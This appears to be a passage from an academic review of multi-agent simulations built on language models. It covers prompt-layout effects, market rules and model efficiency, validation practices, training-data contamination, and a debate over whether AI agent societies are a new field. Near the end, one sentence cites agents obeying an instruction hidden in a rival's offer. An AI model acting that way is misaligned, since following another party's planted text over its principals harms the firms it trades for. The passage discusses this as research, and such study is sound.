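Ye and colleagues separate changes to the situation from changes to its description. In their simulated social network, showing each agent ten posts instead of five raised the share of interactions between agents with the same stance from 54.2 to 56.8 per cent, which is a finding about feeds. If a result depends on the layout of a character description, it is a finding about the software. They propose that researchers test more alternatives the stronger their claims are, test the most for policy advice, and state which alternatives they left out.

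The layout effect is an error if the agents stand in for people, because describing a person in a list doesn't make that person less cooperative. But if the agents are the software that a firm will use, the effect is a real property of that software, as it was when a different prompt changed the prices GPT-4 set. The finding then applies to a particular model with a particular prompt, so the firm would need to test its own model and prompt.

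### The same agents under five sets of rules

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, reversed the prompt test by changing the market's rules while keeping the agents' values, costs and general instructions fixed. Four buyers valued a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible total gain from trade was 120, from three trades. Each combination of model and rules ran in ten markets of five periods each.

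- In a call market, everyone submits one sealed price, and the exchange matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.
- In a posted-price market, one side names take-it-or-leave-it prices, and each agent on the other side accepts one or passes.
- In this version of the continuous double auction, each agent gets one turn per period to accept a standing offer, post a new one or pass.
- In bilateral bargaining, the software pairs buyers and sellers at random. Each names one price, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

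The table shows efficiency as a percentage.

| Rules | All four models | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

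The rules also determined how buyers and sellers split the gains. Buyers received 83.7 per cent when sellers posted the prices and 14.3 per cent when buyers posted them, because the side posting prices tended to make generous offers.

Chupilkin's main conclusion, that the rules shape the outcome, is well supported, but some of these differences would arise with any agents. If every agent named its true value or cost, the call market would reach 100 per cent. Bargaining would reach only about 84 per cent on average, because random pairing sometimes matches a high-value buyer with a high-cost seller. Random pairing therefore accounts for about 16 points of the 32-point gap between the two, and the models' own bidding accounts for the rest. Gemini's scores of 100 and 81 are close to this benchmark, so it seems to have lost little by holding out for better prices under those rules.

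Its 35.2 per cent in the double auction is harder to interpret, because one turn per period is a severe limit and random traders also did badly when they could quote only once. The result should not count against the double auction in general.

The rules that work best differ from model to model, which is the table's most important lesson about institutions. Claude did better in the double auction than in the call market, and Gemini did far better in bargaining than in the double auction. An economist who tested one model could not safely recommend a market design for another. The call market looks like the safest choice of the five, probably because the exchange does the matching and leaves the agents only one decision.

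### Comparison with people and with the field

The older field's remaining test was to compare a simulation with the world, as economists did when they compared random traders with students in the same auction. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how researchers test simulations built with language models, covering 35 studies that used groups of interacting agents to simulate human social behaviour. Twenty-two relied mainly on subjective checks, such as whether raters found the agents believable, including 15 that relied on them entirely. In some studies the rater was a language model. Only four tested the simulation's internal consistency, for example by varying the prompts.

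A single person classified the studies, so a few may be in the wrong category, but that is unlikely to change the overall findings. Larooij and Törnberg also object that many checks examine the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how a feed changes what people share, the researcher should check the patterns of sharing, not whether the prose is realistic.

When a simulation is used to study software agents themselves, its results should be compared with how the same agents behave in a real market, not with how people behave. Evidence of that kind is scarce. Even the study of German petrol stations had to infer which stations used pricing software.

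### Agents that have read about the experiment

Of the 35 studies in the review, 14 mainly checked whether the simulation reproduced a well-known social pattern, which was the most common main check. A rule-based program that reproduces the pattern has at least generated it from its rules, but a language model may only be repeating text from its training data. Barrie and Törnberg raised this problem, called contamination or data leakage, about the naming game.

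Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that researchers can still study group behaviour that differs between models. For example, the size of the minority needed to overturn a convention varied greatly from model to model, and it is hard to see how the models could have copied such different sizes from the same literature. They may still have learned from it the general idea that groups in this game settle on one name.

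Asking a model whether it recognises the experiment is a useful first step, but recognition doesn't prove that the model is acting on what it has read. Two changes to the game would give better evidence.

| Change | An agent that responds to the payoffs | An agent that repeats what it has read |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise: new story and numbers, same incentives | Behaves as before | May behave differently |
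| Novel game: familiar story, new incentives | Behaves differently | Behaves as before |

A researcher could disguise the Prisoner's Dilemma by multiplying Axelrod's payoffs by 10 and adding 7, so that 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 57, 37, 17 and 7, and by changing the story to one about two farms that share a well. The researcher could make a novel game by keeping the famous story but replacing both Axelrod's 5 and 0 with 2. Cooperating then earns 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects, so an agent that still defects is not basing its choice on the payoffs.

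Larooij and Törnberg describe a 2023 experiment in which Hua and colleagues simulated alliances and wars between countries with their names hidden. The team then revealed the names and inserted invented facts to see whether the outcomes changed as expected.

If the layout of a description can move cooperation by 76 points, disguising the game with a new story might change behaviour even in a model with no training data about the game. Researchers would need to test several disguises and several rewordings of the original. They could attribute a change to recognition only if behaviour differed more between the disguised games and the original than among the rewordings.

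Contamination can also mislead researchers who study software for its own sake. An agent that behaves well in the laboratory because it recognises a famous experiment may not behave well in a firm's market, which will not look like that experiment.

### Borrowed terms or a new subject

Researchers disagree about how much of the older field applies to language-model agents at all. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, argue that many such systems use the vocabulary of multi-agent research without its substance. Their complaint has four parts:

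- Companies train language models alone, to answer users, and not to deal with other agents.
- Researchers design environments around text and assume that every agent is a language model.
- Agents usually take turns or work in parallel, instead of acting independently at their own pace, and they exchange ambiguous prose where a structured message would do.
- Few of more than 60 papers on emergent behaviour define a way to measure it.

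The complaint about timing matters because the order in which agents acted made the difference between 16 cultural regions and 9 when Sugarscape was aligned with Axelrod's model. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 papers that dealt with independently timed agents, in a literature of more than 1,400.

Wooldridge co-wrote the critique but is not hostile to the new systems. In his 2026 keynote, he said that language models had "given new life to our old dream" of a team of expert programs that solve problems together.

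Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, regard societies of AI agents as a new object of study, distinct from both single agents and simulations of people. They require such a society to have four properties. Its members have their own objectives, which they can pursue even against the interests of the group. Shared rules constrain them. They decide for themselves how to act. There are many of them, in lasting contact, so the group develops patterns that its members don't have individually. No existing group of AI agents meets this definition. For example, the two-seller markets are too small, and trading algorithms that follow fixed strategies form a society of the firms that own them rather than of AI agents.

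La Malfa and colleagues could reply that these requirements are familiar. Researchers were studying self-interested programs under shared rules in the 1990s, when Shoham and Tennenholtz worked on social laws and conventions, but the proposal cites neither of them. La Malfa and colleagues could also object to how the proposal treats fixed strategies. Lee and colleagues attribute any group pattern among programs with fixed strategies to human design, but nobody designed the price war among the myopic sellers or the segregation on Schelling's board.

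Lee and colleagues could answer that the critique sets a standard for good engineering, while they want to study what agents do once people connect them to one another. Firms are already letting models set prices and make purchases, though nobody trained those models to deal with other agents, and the models' mistakes are part of the subject. Lee and colleagues could add that some failures, such as obeying an instruction hidden in a rival's offer, have no counterpart in the older programs.

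The replies narrow the dispute, because new failures don't by themselves require new methods. A harder disagreement is whether the behaviour of a society can be explained by its individual members. Lee and colleagues hold that nobody can reliably infer one from the other, and they cite the collective bias in the naming game. But the follow-up study by Flint and colleagues predicted that bias closely from the choices of single agents given invented histories. The naming game is simple and its agents have short memories, and the method may fail in a society where agents hold long conversations and keep notes. If it does, the case for a separate science will be much stronger.
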